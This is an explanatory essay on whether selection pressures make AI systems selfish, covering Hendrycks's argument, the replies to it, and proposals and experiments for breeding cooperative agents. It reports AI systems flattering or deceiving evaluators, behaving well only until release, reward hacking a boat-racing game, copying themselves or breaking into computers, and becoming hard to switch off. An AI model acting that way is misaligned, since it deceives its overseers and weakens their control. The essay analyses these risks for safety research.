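Developers also select among whole models. They can train several versions, test them and continue from the best one. Breeding AI systems for cooperation, as some have proposed, would mean making cooperation part of this test.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers what would happen if AI systems designed their own successors while people decided how much computing power each one got. Biological mutations are small and random, but a successor designed by an AI system might have little in common with its parent. Fitness then needn't increase, because if each program designs only a slightly worse one, selection has nothing better to choose from. Harris proves that fitness does converge to the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of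 passing on a copy of itself.

But fitness here is whatever people decide to reward. Harris finds that if a program can raise its score by deceiving its evaluators as well as by being capable, selection favours both deception and capability. Suppose versions that flatter their evaluators score 11, otherwise identical versions score 10, and each is copied in proportion to its score. If flatterers start as 10% of the population, they make up 22% after ten generations and 93% after fifty.

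Harris suggests basing reproduction on a well-defined computational task, without human judgement. That would remove the advantage of flattery, but AI systems also exploit automatically computed scores. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling past the same three targets. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the course, but it scored more than programs that finished.

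### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is mainly concerned with competition between companies and between countries. His argument has four main premises:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition, more than anyone's intentions, will decide which systems spread.
3. Systems that behave selfishly will spread fastest.
4. The mechanisms that sustain cooperation in nature won't protect people.

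He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of their future to them.

He has a good case for the first premise. Many AI systems exist, developers build new ones from old ones, and users adopt some more than others. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. What counts as an individual is less clear. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models AI lineages whose reproduction depends on how people respond to them, notes that instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure. One fault can therefore affect them all at once, which is not true of separate animals.

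For the second premise, Hendrycks points to the history of AI. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers have since moved to neural networks that nobody fully understands, because they perform better. He expects competition to continue this trend. One company might tell its AI agents not to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they do better, and other companies copy them. People also stop checking an agent's work once it has gone months without needing correction. Eventually AI systems may develop their own successors, perhaps producing several generations within minutes.

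The third premise depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that spreads a system's information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. If one AI system is easy to switch off and another has become part of a company's daily operations, the second is more likely to survive. A system that only appears useful can spread just as well as one that is useful. Seeking power can also help a system spread, because a system with more resources is better at the tasks its owner gives it.

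For the fourth premise, he goes through several of the mechanisms that support cooperation in nature. Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer. He draws a comparison with ravens, which we rarely cooperate with because they can do little for us. The condition for repeated play, w > c/b, implies the same. If an AI system loses 5 by helping a person and gains only 4 from the person's help, even certainty of meeting again isn't enough to sustain cooperation.

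Kin selection would lead AI systems to favour each other over people, because their relatedness to people is practically zero. Hendrycks says that the cost-benefit ratio has to be greater than relatedness for kin selection to favour helping, when it has to be smaller. His conclusion still holds because relatedness is so low. Competition between groups would help people only if groups that included them did better than groups made up entirely of AI systems. It would also favour hostility towards outsiders.

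His treatment of reputation is less convincing because he combines it with direct reciprocity. Unlike direct reciprocity, reputation can protect someone who has nothing to offer. A person who is cruel to animals may lose friends, although the animals can't retaliate. An AI system that mistreated people could similarly lose the cooperation of anyone who saw it and cared. But if the only witnesses whose cooperation mattered were other AI systems, reputation would protect people only if those systems cared how people were treated.

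Hendrycks also doubts that greater intelligence would make AI systems moral. For that to happen, there would have to be moral truths that reason can discover, those truths would have to be good for people, and AI systems would have to act on them. He puts more hope in better training objectives, an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and a coalition of AI systems and people that could restrain defectors.

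### Natural selection or breeding?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions leave out who or what does the selecting. Dogs meet all three conditions, but people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient, and often kill those that bite, so selection produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich expect selfishness only from blind selection, in which nobody chooses and anything that helps an individual reproduce spreads. They think Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

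A population can be called domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI built it, not because GPT-4 copied itself and outcompeted other models in the wild. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army may want AI systems that kill.

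In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) adds that breeding has never fully removed wolf instincts from dogs, or the instinct to struggle from cattle on their way to slaughter. AI systems have no wild ancestors, but they learn from the writing of people, who do have them.

Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding. He says that developers who select whatever keeps them competitive are only passing on market pressure. Developers also can't select against behaviour they can't see. Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them, and an AI system might likewise behave well until its release.

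Boudry and Friederich consider this circular, because a system that hides its selfishness to survive must already be selfish. For selection to be the cause, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to the idea that selection creates systems that secretly scheme, but deceptive behaviour can spread without any selfish motive. In the flattery example, the flatterers took over because they scored one point more, which didn't require any understanding of why flattery scored higher.

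Boudry and Friederich also dispute that competition makes products dangerous. Flying has become much safer in a competitive industry, because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators enforce standards. Nuclear power has become safer too. They admit that AI has far more uses than either, which makes it harder to regulate, and that its developers don't understand its inner workings. But they argue that breeders, despite occasionally producing poisonous potatoes, managed for centuries without understanding genetics.

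Market competition encourages safety in aviation because the passengers who choose the airline would themselves die in a crash. But the buyer of an AI agent that deceives other people may not suffer from the deception, and may even profit from it. In such cases competition gives developers much less reason to make their products safe, and more depends on the law.

*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts the distinction but thinks ecosystem scenarios are further off than *Evolvable AI* suggests.

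*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong too. Developers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails dangerously in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of finding no failures. In use, at ten million conversations a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

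Their other objection concerns the comparison with dogs. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that breeders selected animals for traits that made no difference to human control. A sheep with more wool, for example, is no better at escaping. But developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may make them harder to control. Domesticating AI could therefore weaken human control over it, which has no real precedent among farm animals.

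Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into computers to do so. They claim only that this behaviour could allow blind selection to begin, not that it evolved. For that to happen, the copies would also have to vary, find computing power and survive attempts to remove them. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems which reproduced and competed without human control would be dangerous. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, in which case it wouldn't be blind either.

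### Selfish behaviour and selfish motives

A parent who gets up at night to feed a baby is selfish in the evolutionary sense, because the parent's genes benefit. But the parent's motive may be pure concern for the child. Even if selection favours AI systems that get themselves copied, those systems won't necessarily care only about themselves. If people keep the systems that care about them and discard the rest, genuine concern for people could spread.

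Pretending to care takes more ability than caring, because the system has to know when people are evaluating it, work out what they want to see, and keep up the act for as long as necessary. A system that could do this reliably would do just as well as one that cares, and it could still cheat when nobody is watching. Developers have a chance to remove selfish motives before systems reach that point, as long as their tests can find those motives.

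Some of the disagreement is only about the meaning of "selfish". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for its usefulness, and that this makes it submissive and sycophantic, "the opposite of selfish". Hendrycks also expects AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, which is selfish by his definition if it spreads the system at the user's expense. He even counts a system as selfish if it does someone's job efficiently and leaves them unemployed. Predicting selfishness in this sense is much easier to defend than predicting that AI systems will want power for themselves.

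### Which premises hold up?

The first premise holds, but it implies only that traits that get AI systems copied will become more common. The second premise is partly right. Competition limits which traits developers can select for, but regulation and customers' concern for their own safety can change which products succeed.

Only a weaker form of the third premise holds. Selection favours traits that help a system pass tests and please the people choosing between systems, and these can include flattery, deception and making itself hard to replace. Hendrycks doesn't show that selection favours a general drive for power while people control which systems get copied, and most of the evidence from nature comes from animals that nobody bred. The fourth premise describes a future in which AI systems no longer need people. For now, people supply the computing power, so they have a great deal to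 offer or withhold.

It also matters whether competition is selecting AI systems or the companies that make them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists selection pressures as one of several risk factors and notes that earlier evolutionary work concentrated on competitive pressure among firms and states. A company that spends less on safety may outgrow its rivals even if its models have no selfish tendencies. Making the models more cooperative would do little about that, because the pressure falls on the company.

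## What is the proposal to select for cooperation in communities of models?

Developers decide which AI systems to copy, so they could copy the ones that cooperate. Several people have proposed training many models together, in environments where each model's results depend on what the others do, and keeping the models or communities that cooperate best. They hope these models would continue to cooperate after training, including with people.

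### Never being sure of being the strongest

*Half-baked alignment idea*, a post by ozb on the forum LessWrong, suggests using reinforcement learning to train agents of very different intelligence in a shared world. Food is plentiful, but several agents have to work together to get it. Weak agents can gang up on a strong one, and almost every agent can expect to meet a much smarter one eventually. The rewards favour tit for tat with a bias towards cooperation, much like generous tit for tat. ozb hopes agents would learn to respect weaker agents because they want stronger ones to respect them.

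This addresses the problem Hendrycks illustrated with ravens, that the strong gain little by cooperating with the weak. In ozb's world, the reward can come from someone else. Suppose a strong agent loses 5 by helping a weak one, and an even stronger agent may later give 15 to those who treated the weak well. The helper gains on average if there is more than a one in three chance that such an agent turns up and knows what happened, which is the same condition as for reputation.

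If every agent knew its rank, cooperation could unravel as it does in a repeated game with a known last round. The strongest agent would have no stronger agent to impress, so it would have no reason to reward others for treating the weak well. The second strongest would then have no reason to treat them well, and so on down the ranks. ozb would therefore include cases in which an agent is the smartest for a while and then a smarter one arrives.

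ozb also suggests "reincarnating" agents at a level of intelligence they can't predict. That wouldn't be enough by itself, because an agent that never helped anyone could still accept help in its weaker lives. Others would have to remember how it had behaved. In a follow-up post, ozb lets reincarnated agents carry grudges, so a weak agent that someone mistreats may come back smarter.

One commenter pointed out that an AI system that kept learning after training might notice that it could do well without cooperating with people. ozb replied that only part of the system, a "conscience", would learn in this environment. The conscience would then stay fixed and set goals for a separate "brain", such as a language model, which might be smarter than the conscience.

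The same discussion raised the concern that an agent could do just enough to look cooperative, or deceive the others, which might start an arms race between deception and detection. ozb answered that genuine altruism is hard to fake, so evolution favours some of it, especially when cooperation brings large benefits and resources aren't scarce. If agents vote on which of them get resources, an agent could also build a swarm of simple agents that always vote for it. ozb conceded that this was a legitimate point.

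To protect people, ozb later proposed making some agents impossible to copy, as humans are, and taking points from every agent whenever one of these uncopyable agents came to harm. A commenter on the follow-up post replied that a huge penalty would make most of the other rules redundant, while with a smaller one an agent could sometimes gain more by killing than it lost. Other agents would then have a reason to stop it, but policing takes resources, so the commenter expected a steady number of rogues to survive, some unpunished, as some Hawks survive among Doves.

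### Simulated worlds with human judges

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jake Cannell proposed relying on human judges. A "simbox" is a closed simulation in which developers raise a small society of agents. Panels of people score how altruistically the agents behave, and developers then improve the most promising designs. They select mainly among designs (a network's structure and how it learns) and less among individual agents. ozb considers the forum proposal more concrete than Cannell's about how agents would acquire morals, because it uses game theory to design the rewards.

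Cannell expects altruism to come from the design of the agents. They start by seeking "empowerment", roughly the ability to influence their own future, because this drives them to learn. As they grow up among others, they learn to predict what the others want. The design then connects those predictions to the agents' own goals, so that they come to want what is good for the others. Cannell compares this to selfish children becoming altruistic adults. The purpose of the simulations is to find designs in which this change succeeds.

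Agents never see their scores or learn that they live in a simulation. Cannell would give them low-tech worlds with magic in place of technology, so that they have no concept of a computer. He would also avoid religions in which a god judges people's altruism after death, because even a selfish agent would behave well if it believed in such a god.

In the final test, one agent has won enough power to decide the fate of its world. It can either sacrifice itself to bring all the others back to life and give them lasting power, or keep permanent power and leave them dead. A selfish agent has no reason to choose the sacrifice, since it would gain nothing from their gratitude and has no retaliation to fear. The choice tests whether the agent values the others for their own sake. Cannell also suggests copying the other agents out of several finished simulations and letting them choose which winner's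 world to live in.

Keeping the scores secret stops an agent from learning to please the judges. But developers still use the scores to choose between designs, so a design that only looks altruistic has the same kind of advantage as the flatterers in the earlier example. Cannell would also let the judges inspect the agents' thoughts, which helps only if people can interpret those thoughts correctly.

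*Blog post review*, a response on LessWrong, argues that developers probably could not afford large enough simulations. A simulated village might reveal many types of psychopathy, it says, but a bigger society would be needed to show how an agent treats outsiders. Cannell replied that large populations are cheap to run if agents share most of their parameters. He estimates that 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents this way. However, agents that share so much are in effect close relatives, so they are a poor test of how an agent would treat strangers. Cannell also warns that too much sharing would create a "hivemind".

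### Organic alignment

Softmax is a research lab founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, according to *Alignment first intelligence later*. The lab models its approach on living bodies. Its *Align to flourish* (2025) describes "organic alignment" as what happens when individuals who depend on each other come to share the goal of the whole group's flourishing. Liver and muscle cells, for example, do different jobs but both serve the organism.

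Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. It argues that a hierarchy works only until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI system gets smarter. It plans to train agents in simple games until small groups align. Each group would then act as a larger agent and learn to align with other groups. Softmax would repeat this at ever larger scales until the agents could align with people.

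Cooperation is unusually easy for cells. Cells in one body have almost identical genes, so their relatedness is close to 1, and most can pass on their genes only by helping the body reproduce. AI agents from competing developers have neither of these reasons to cooperate. Even in bodies, some cells multiply at the expense of the rest, which is cancer. Shear has said that failures of organic alignment look like cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups. He thinks a group of agents would also need something like an immune system. Such a system would punish defectors, and it would protect the group only if it were stronger than they are.

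Metta AI, an open-source project, builds relatedness into its agents' rewards. The agents live in a grid world where they gather resources, turn them into energy, and can share with or attack each other. Pairs of agents have kinship scores, and shared rewards imitate family bonds. Suppose an agent receives a share r of whatever its partner gains. Giving up 5 units of reward so that the partner gains 15 then raises the agent's own total if r is above one-third, which is the condition given by Hamilton's rule. Between strangers r is zero, so cooperation needs another incentive.

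*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) sets out Softmax's case for a new kind of training. The title comes from a poll in which everyone presses one of two buttons. People who press red always survive, while those who press blue survive only if a majority presses blue. Agarwal reports that language models often chose blue when they answered quickly and red more often when they reasoned at length, though small changes in wording also changed their answers.

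The argument for pressing red is that it is never worse for the person who does it. Agarwal calls this reasoning valid but "disastrously incomplete", because it leaves out how whole populations behave. If 10% of people press the wrong button by mistake, nobody dies when everyone meant to press blue, but those 10% die when everyone meant to press red.

Selection among individuals would still never favour blue. When most people press blue, those who press red survive just as often, so they can become more common by chance. Once blue loses its majority, everyone who presses it dies. But selection among whole populations could favour blue, because populations where most people press blue lose fewer people to mistakes.

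Agarwal argues that current training methods don't teach models to deal with such situations. Models learn from human ratings to be assistants that people like, and from maths and coding problems to find the correct answer. Agarwal's alternative, "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution", would reward agents for understanding each other and continuing to cooperate even when they have incentives to defect. They would practise bargaining, forming coalitions and repairing trust.

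Agarwal compares training models to cooperate with training them to program. Models had read a great deal about programming, but they got much better at it once training gave them feedback on whether their answers were right. But developers can run a program to see if it works, while there is no equally clear test of whether an agent has cooperated well, and Agarwal doesn't propose one. Agarwal also acknowledges that agents in such a world might get better at defecting and hiding their motives.

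Softmax now hosts multiplayer games called Coworlds, in which people and their coding agents compete and cooperate in ranked leagues. Softmax's *Build and evaluate agents in Coworlds* presents the games as a way to study how agents learn to cooperate, specialise and form groups. The company says the skills agents learn there carry over to the real world, but this prediction still needs testing. Softmax's *Essays and research* also lists two essays that Bloomin and Shear published in October 2026, one on where trust in AI systems comes from and one comparing the main approaches to alignment.

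### Running the selection

A developer trying any version of this would have to make roughly the same choices, and the theory is relevant to each.

1. Start with a varied population. Selection can only spread behaviour that already exists, and reciprocators often have to be common enough to find each other. If everyone plays everyone else and w = 0.9, a population of 100 needs at least eight tit for tat players before they outscore players who always defect. Copies of one model with different instructions may provide less variety than they seem to.

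2. Choose the games. Some of them have to be social dilemmas, in which defecting pays at least in the short run. Food that several agents must gather together is closer to a Stag Hunt, where even a selfish agent cooperates if it expects the others to. Doing well in that game doesn't show how an agent would behave when it could gain by defecting. Changing the payoffs from game to game also makes it harder to succeed by memorising moves.

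3. Decide who meets whom and what they remember. Reciprocity needs agents that expect to meet again, recognise each other and remember what happened, without knowing which round is the last. If partners keep changing, agents need reliable information about each other's reputations.

4. Choose what to score. This can be each agent's own payoff, the total payoff of its community, or the opinion of human judges.

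5. Copy the winners. When whole communities compete, it helps to have many small ones and not to move agents between them. By Nowak's condition for group selection, dividing 100 agents into two groups of fifty instead of ten groups of ten raises the benefit needed from 2 to 26 times the cost.

6. Vary the copies. Developers can change an agent's parameters or instructions, or train it further. A steady supply of new strategies helped cooperation last in Nowak's larger simulated populations. The games should also include occasional mistakes, to weed out strategies that, like tit for tat, recover from them badly.

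7. Test the result on strangers. An agent that helps only its own kind can pass every earlier step, as the "parochial cooperator" of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues might. The test should therefore include agents from other training runs, determined defectors and people. Softmax's *CoGames* is a set of games for a benchmark of this type, which measures how well agents work with both people and other AI systems. Developers also have to avoid choosing winners by their results on this test, because the strangers would then become part of the training.

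### Copying the best agents or the best communities

What the developer scores can decide the outcome by itself. In the earlier public good example, everyone has a baseline payoff of 1, and each cooperator gives up 1 to add 3 to a pool that ten members share. A community starts with eight cooperators and two defectors. After each round, the developer keeps the five agents with the highest payoffs and makes two copies of each.

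| Round | Cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Agents the developer copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2 defectors, 3 cooperators |
| 2 | 60% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 defectors, 1 cooperator |
| 3 | 20% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5 defectors |
| 4 | 0% | none left | 1.0 | 5 defectors |

The developer picked the most successful agents every time, and the average payoff still fell from 2.6 to 1.

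Now suppose the developer has two communities, one with eight cooperators and one with two, and copies the whole community that has the higher total payoff. The first earns 26 and the second 14, so a copy of the first replaces the second. Both communities now have 80% cooperators, and they stay that way until a member changes. If a defector becomes a cooperator, its community earns 28 and replaces the other, while if a cooperator becomes a defector, its community earns 24 and is replaced.

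The winning community still contains two defectors, and they are its highest scorers. A developer who releases one member at random has a one in five chance of releasing a defector, and choosing the highest scorer guarantees it. So the developer would have to release the whole community or test each member separately.

Selection within communities can also cancel the benefit of copying whole communities. Suppose the developer copies the top-scoring half within each community before comparing the two. The better community then falls from 80% cooperators to 60%, then 20%, then 0%, as before, and copying it gives the other community the same problem. Reinforcement learning that rewards each agent only for its own payoff can have a similar effect, because every agent in this game gains by defecting. So can a league that ranks agents by their own payoffs, unless repeated play or reputation makes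 cooperation worthwhile for the individual.

One way around this is to fill each community with copies of a single agent. Ten cooperators earn 3 each and ten defectors earn 1 each, so the agents with the highest payoffs are now cooperators. In terms of Hamilton's rule, relatedness is 1. But agents selected this way have never played against a defector, and they may cooperate only with copies of themselves.

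### Other ways to get cooperation

Developers could also change the incentives directly. In the same public good, an agent that contributes 1 gets 0.3 back, so it loses 0.7. The table shows how different rewards and penalties would change that.

| What counts for the agent | Gain from contributing |
|---|---|
| Its own payoff | −0.7 |
| Its own payoff, plus a bonus of 1 for contributing | +0.3 |
| The community's total payoff | +2 |
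| Its own payoff, minus a fine of 1 whenever it defects | +0.3 |
| Its own payoff, minus a fine of 1 for half of its defections | −0.2 |

Giving agents a bonus for cooperating assumes that developers can recognise cooperation. This is easy in the example, where an agent either contributes or doesn't, and a bonus would be simpler there than running competing communities. It is harder when an agent can seem helpful without being so. In the discussion of ozb's post, a commenter asked why developers who could tell good thoughts from bad would need a simulated society, when they could train an agent directly to have good ones. Another participant answered that nobody can reliably tell them apart in all situations. That is a reason to distrust direct rewards, but developers who select communities also have to judge whether the winners are cooperating in a way that people would want.

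If every agent is rewarded for the community's total payoff, developers only have to measure that total and don't need to recognise cooperation. But each agent has to learn which of its own actions helped, and this is harder in a larger community. A contribution raises the total by 2, but if each of nine other agents contributes at random half the time, their choices typically shift the total by about 3 in either direction. With 99 others, the typical shift is about 10, and an agent would need roughly eleven times as many rounds to detect the effect of its own contribution.

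The problem is worse when agents can't see who helped them. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of a neighbour who leaves a parking space free. You benefit even if you never see the neighbour decide not to take it. They study this in a grid world where each agent gets a reward for unlocking its own door, and all the agents unlocking theirs earns a larger collective reward.

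Group rewards can also produce lazy agents, which receive the same reward as the others while doing little. Copying whole communities has the same weakness, because it copies the two defectors in the winning community along with everyone else.

Institutions such as laws and reputation systems can make it in even a selfish agent's interest to cooperate. They don't depend on how an agent was trained, which matters when agents from many developers interact, because a developer that selects for cooperation in its own communities of models doesn't change the agents that others train. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, similarly argue that once AI agents work together, safety will depend on the world they share as well as on each model.

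This approach assumes that someone can detect defection and impose a penalty that matters to the agent. In the example, a fine of 1 deters defection only if the institution catches more than 70% of defections. If it catches 10%, the fine has to be more than 7. Because the agent's motives stay the same, it will still defect whenever it expects not to be caught.

The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) describes a project by the psychologist Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution. They plan to test which mechanisms from human societies help populations of AI agents cooperate. Punishing others usually leaves the punisher worse off, but with AI agents the designers can decide who bears that burden. They could assign punishment to a separate system that doesn't compete with the others, which would avoid the free-riding problem that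 human punishers face.

Levine and Muthukrishna also warn that sanctions can enforce harmful norms as well as good ones, and that agents may cooperate at the expense of outsiders. They will therefore judge the agents' norms by explicit standards of fairness. Selecting communities carries a similar risk. If a community of sellers' agents agreed to keep prices high, it would have a higher total payoff than one whose members competed, and the developer would copy it unless the score included the buyers' losses.

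## What happened when learning agents were trained under such selection?

Agents that learn only from their own reward usually end up defecting in social dilemmas, as the theory predicts. Researchers have got them to cooperate by changing how the agents are scored for selection, whom they play, or whether they take each other's learning into account. The agents in these experiments range from learners that keep a small table of numbers to language models with billions of parameters.

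### Selecting what agents care about

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind trained a population of 50 agents on two five-player games.

- In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they pick. Apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean up polluted water, which earns nothing.
- In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group ends up with less.

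In both games an agent can also spend 1 point to fine another agent 50.

Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions and learned from reward during play. In most versions it also had a tiny reward network, which took as input the points each player had earned recently and added a bonus or penalty to the agent's own reward. An agent could therefore get a bonus when others did well, and learn to clean for that reason. The reward network changed only by selection, in which the training program replaced low scorers with slightly altered copies of high scorers.

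The table shows the group's total score. A group gets 400 in Harvest if everyone picks as fast as possible.

| Who plays together | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | None | 0 | 400 |
| Random agents | One for each agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Agents of similar cooperativeness | None | 0 | 400 |
| Agents of similar cooperativeness | One for each agent | Very high | Very high |
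| Random agents | One shared by the group | Very high | Very high |

With random groups and separate reward networks, an agent that left to clean scored less than those that stayed to pick apples. Selection therefore removed the reward networks that made agents clean.

Grouping similar agents protected the cleaners from free riders, but it achieved nothing without reward networks. This is probably because cleaning earned an agent more cooperative partners only in the next game, while the agent learned from its points in the current one. The grouping also relied on a measure of cooperativeness that agents couldn't fake, such as the time they had spent cleaning in Cleanup.

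The shared version needed no such measure, because five randomly chosen policy networks all used the same reward network. Selection scored the reward network by the group's total points and each policy network by its own. No player could have a more selfish reward network than the others, so a reward network could succeed only by helping the whole group. In terms of Hamilton's rule, the players' relatedness was 1 with respect to their reward networks. This avoids one problem with copying whole communities, which is that the winning community can include defectors.

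The two games produced different reward networks. In Cleanup it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding, while Harvest seemed to need a more complex rule that also discouraged overpicking. Wang and colleagues see this as a reason to evolve such preferences instead of designing them by hand. But their agents had perfect knowledge of each other's rewards, which real agents would rarely have. And since all five players shared a reward network, the results don't show how such agents would treat a selfish newcomer.

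### Programs that have to copy themselves

In that experiment, the training program copied the agents, which used none of their own resources to reproduce. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that have to copy themselves and use energy to do it. The experiment began with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code. In every round, each program received 24 units of energy and met a partner. Each instruction used 1 unit, and a program reproduced by writing its own code over its partner's. A hand-written program can do this in 11 bytes.

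One instruction lets a program steal energy from its partner, but a fifth of the stolen energy is lost. Suppose a program uses 11 units of energy to copy itself, and a thief takes 16 units from its partner. The table shows each program's change in energy.

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't steal | 13 | −3 |
| Steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

The programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners and kept no memory of each other. Self-copying programs still evolved from the random code, and stealing fell to low levels.

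Jha and colleagues attribute this to the link between energy and speed. A program with 60 units of energy runs three instructions for every one run by a partner with 20. When two programs steal from each other, both lose energy, slow down and may fail to finish copying themselves. Programs that don't steal build up energy between rounds and run faster in later ones. In one case the researchers traced, such a program stopped a stealing program partway through and overwrote it.

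Energy loss can't be the whole explanation. When Jha and colleagues made stealing easier to evolve and varied its efficiency from 25% to 95%, the share of thieves stayed between 17% and 21%, with no upward trend. Larger thefts should starve thieves sooner, and in a separate test without mutation, thieves did become rarer when the amount taken per theft rose from 16 to 32 units. But there was no steady pattern over a wider range of amounts. The share of thieves was 11% at 4 units, 31% at 16, 8% at 24 and 30% at 64.

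A simpler model suggests that the timing of reproduction matters. Its payoffs are T = 3.5, R = 2, P = −0.5 and S = −2, and the player with more energy is more likely to replace the other with a copy of itself.

| Order of events | Who takes over |
|---|---|
| Play, compare energy, copy | Defectors |
| Compare energy, play, copy | Cooperators |
| Compare energy, copy, play | Cooperators |

In the first order, a defector can use what it has just taken from a cooperator to win the contest to reproduce. In the second, that gain comes too late to affect the current contest. In the third, the two players are identical by the time they play, so cooperators get 2 each and defectors lose 0.5 each. When the order could evolve, cooperators took over as long as mutual defection didn't add energy, and they kept a substantial share even when it did. A developer who copies agents based on their results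 in the game they have just played is using the first order.

Cooperation also survived in a harder version in which programs earned energy by doing sums. If both solved a joint problem, each got 6 units of reward. If both solved their own problems, each got 5. If one solved the joint problem and the other then solved its own, the first got 2 and the second got 7. The programs came to favour the joint problem, especially when they met only their neighbours. Meeting neighbours mattered even more when some places supplied much more energy than others. Populations with random partners then remained simple and short of energy, while those in which programs met only neighbours developed complex programs.

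"Cooperation" here means only that a program leaves energy for its partner's future use instead of stealing it. The program still reproduces by overwriting its partner's code. The experiment therefore shows only that scarcity can limit one destructive behaviour.

### Learning whom to play

Other experiments leave out selection between agents and change only what each agent learns. Many use Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and usually takes the best one. After each action it updates its estimate:

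new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, as the continuation probability w does. With γ = 0.9, getting 3 in every round is worth 30, the same total that each of two tit for tat players can expect when w = 0.9.

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, had Q-learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. When paired at random, the agents learned to defect and never stopped. In the other version, each agent saw what everyone had done in their last game and then picked a partner, who couldn't refuse.

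Choice of partner led to cooperation, but only after a period of exploitation:

1. At first agents picked partners badly and learned to defect.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick partners who had just cooperated, and they mostly defected against them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, agents increasingly retaliated against defectors. Exploitation fell, and by 10,000 episodes mutual cooperation was the most common outcome.
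4. After about 15,000 episodes, most interactions were mutually cooperative and most agents played a form of tit for tat.

Defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 3, but it deters others who might have chosen the defector for the next game. If they would have cooperated, the defector loses more by missing even one such game than it gained by defecting.

The agents' version of tit for tat copied a partner's last move, no matter whom it was played against, so it worked partly through reputation. As with other simple reputations, an agent that had punished a defector looked like a defector itself, and others were less likely to choose it. Unconditional cooperators avoided this problem and earned the most during the third phase, although they depended on other agents to punish defectors.

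The outcome also depended on how often agents tried a random move. When they experimented more, the later phases came sooner, but they cooperated less in the end. When they experimented too little, they didn't reach cooperation even after twice as many episodes. Selection won't necessarily produce the right amount of experimenting. Mintz and Fu studied learning agents that also reproduced and died, and found that selection could raise the amount of experimenting, lower it or hold it at an intermediate level, depending on the game.

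Learners can also form clusters of cooperators by refusing to play with defectors. Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed agents on a grid where two neighbours played only if both agreed. The agents learned to avoid defectors, and they cooperated more than agents in a standard evolutionary model. But their training also helped them by comparing their own results with the population's average payoff from the alternative move.

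### How much information learners need

*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents cooperate more when they can see more of what others do, using 2,500 Q-learners on a grid. Each learner saw how many of its neighbours had cooperated, then made one move that applied to all of them. The number of neighbours ranged from one to twelve.

Cooperation peaked at three neighbours. With one neighbour, agents cooperated only when they happened to try a random move. With three, they cooperated for about 6 rounds at a time and defected for about 15. With twelve, an agent had to learn what to do in 13 situations, many of which hardly ever came up. It kept changing its behaviour and rarely cooperated for more than one round in a row.

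These results came from a very mild dilemma, in which cooperating with a neighbour cost 0.1 and gave the neighbour 1.1, or 11 times the cost. By Nowak's condition for fixed neighbours, selection would favour cooperation when each agent has up to ten neighbours. Under selection, too many neighbours prevent cooperation because clusters no longer protect cooperators. The problem for Ku and colleagues' learners was instead that they couldn't learn a consistent response to so many situations.

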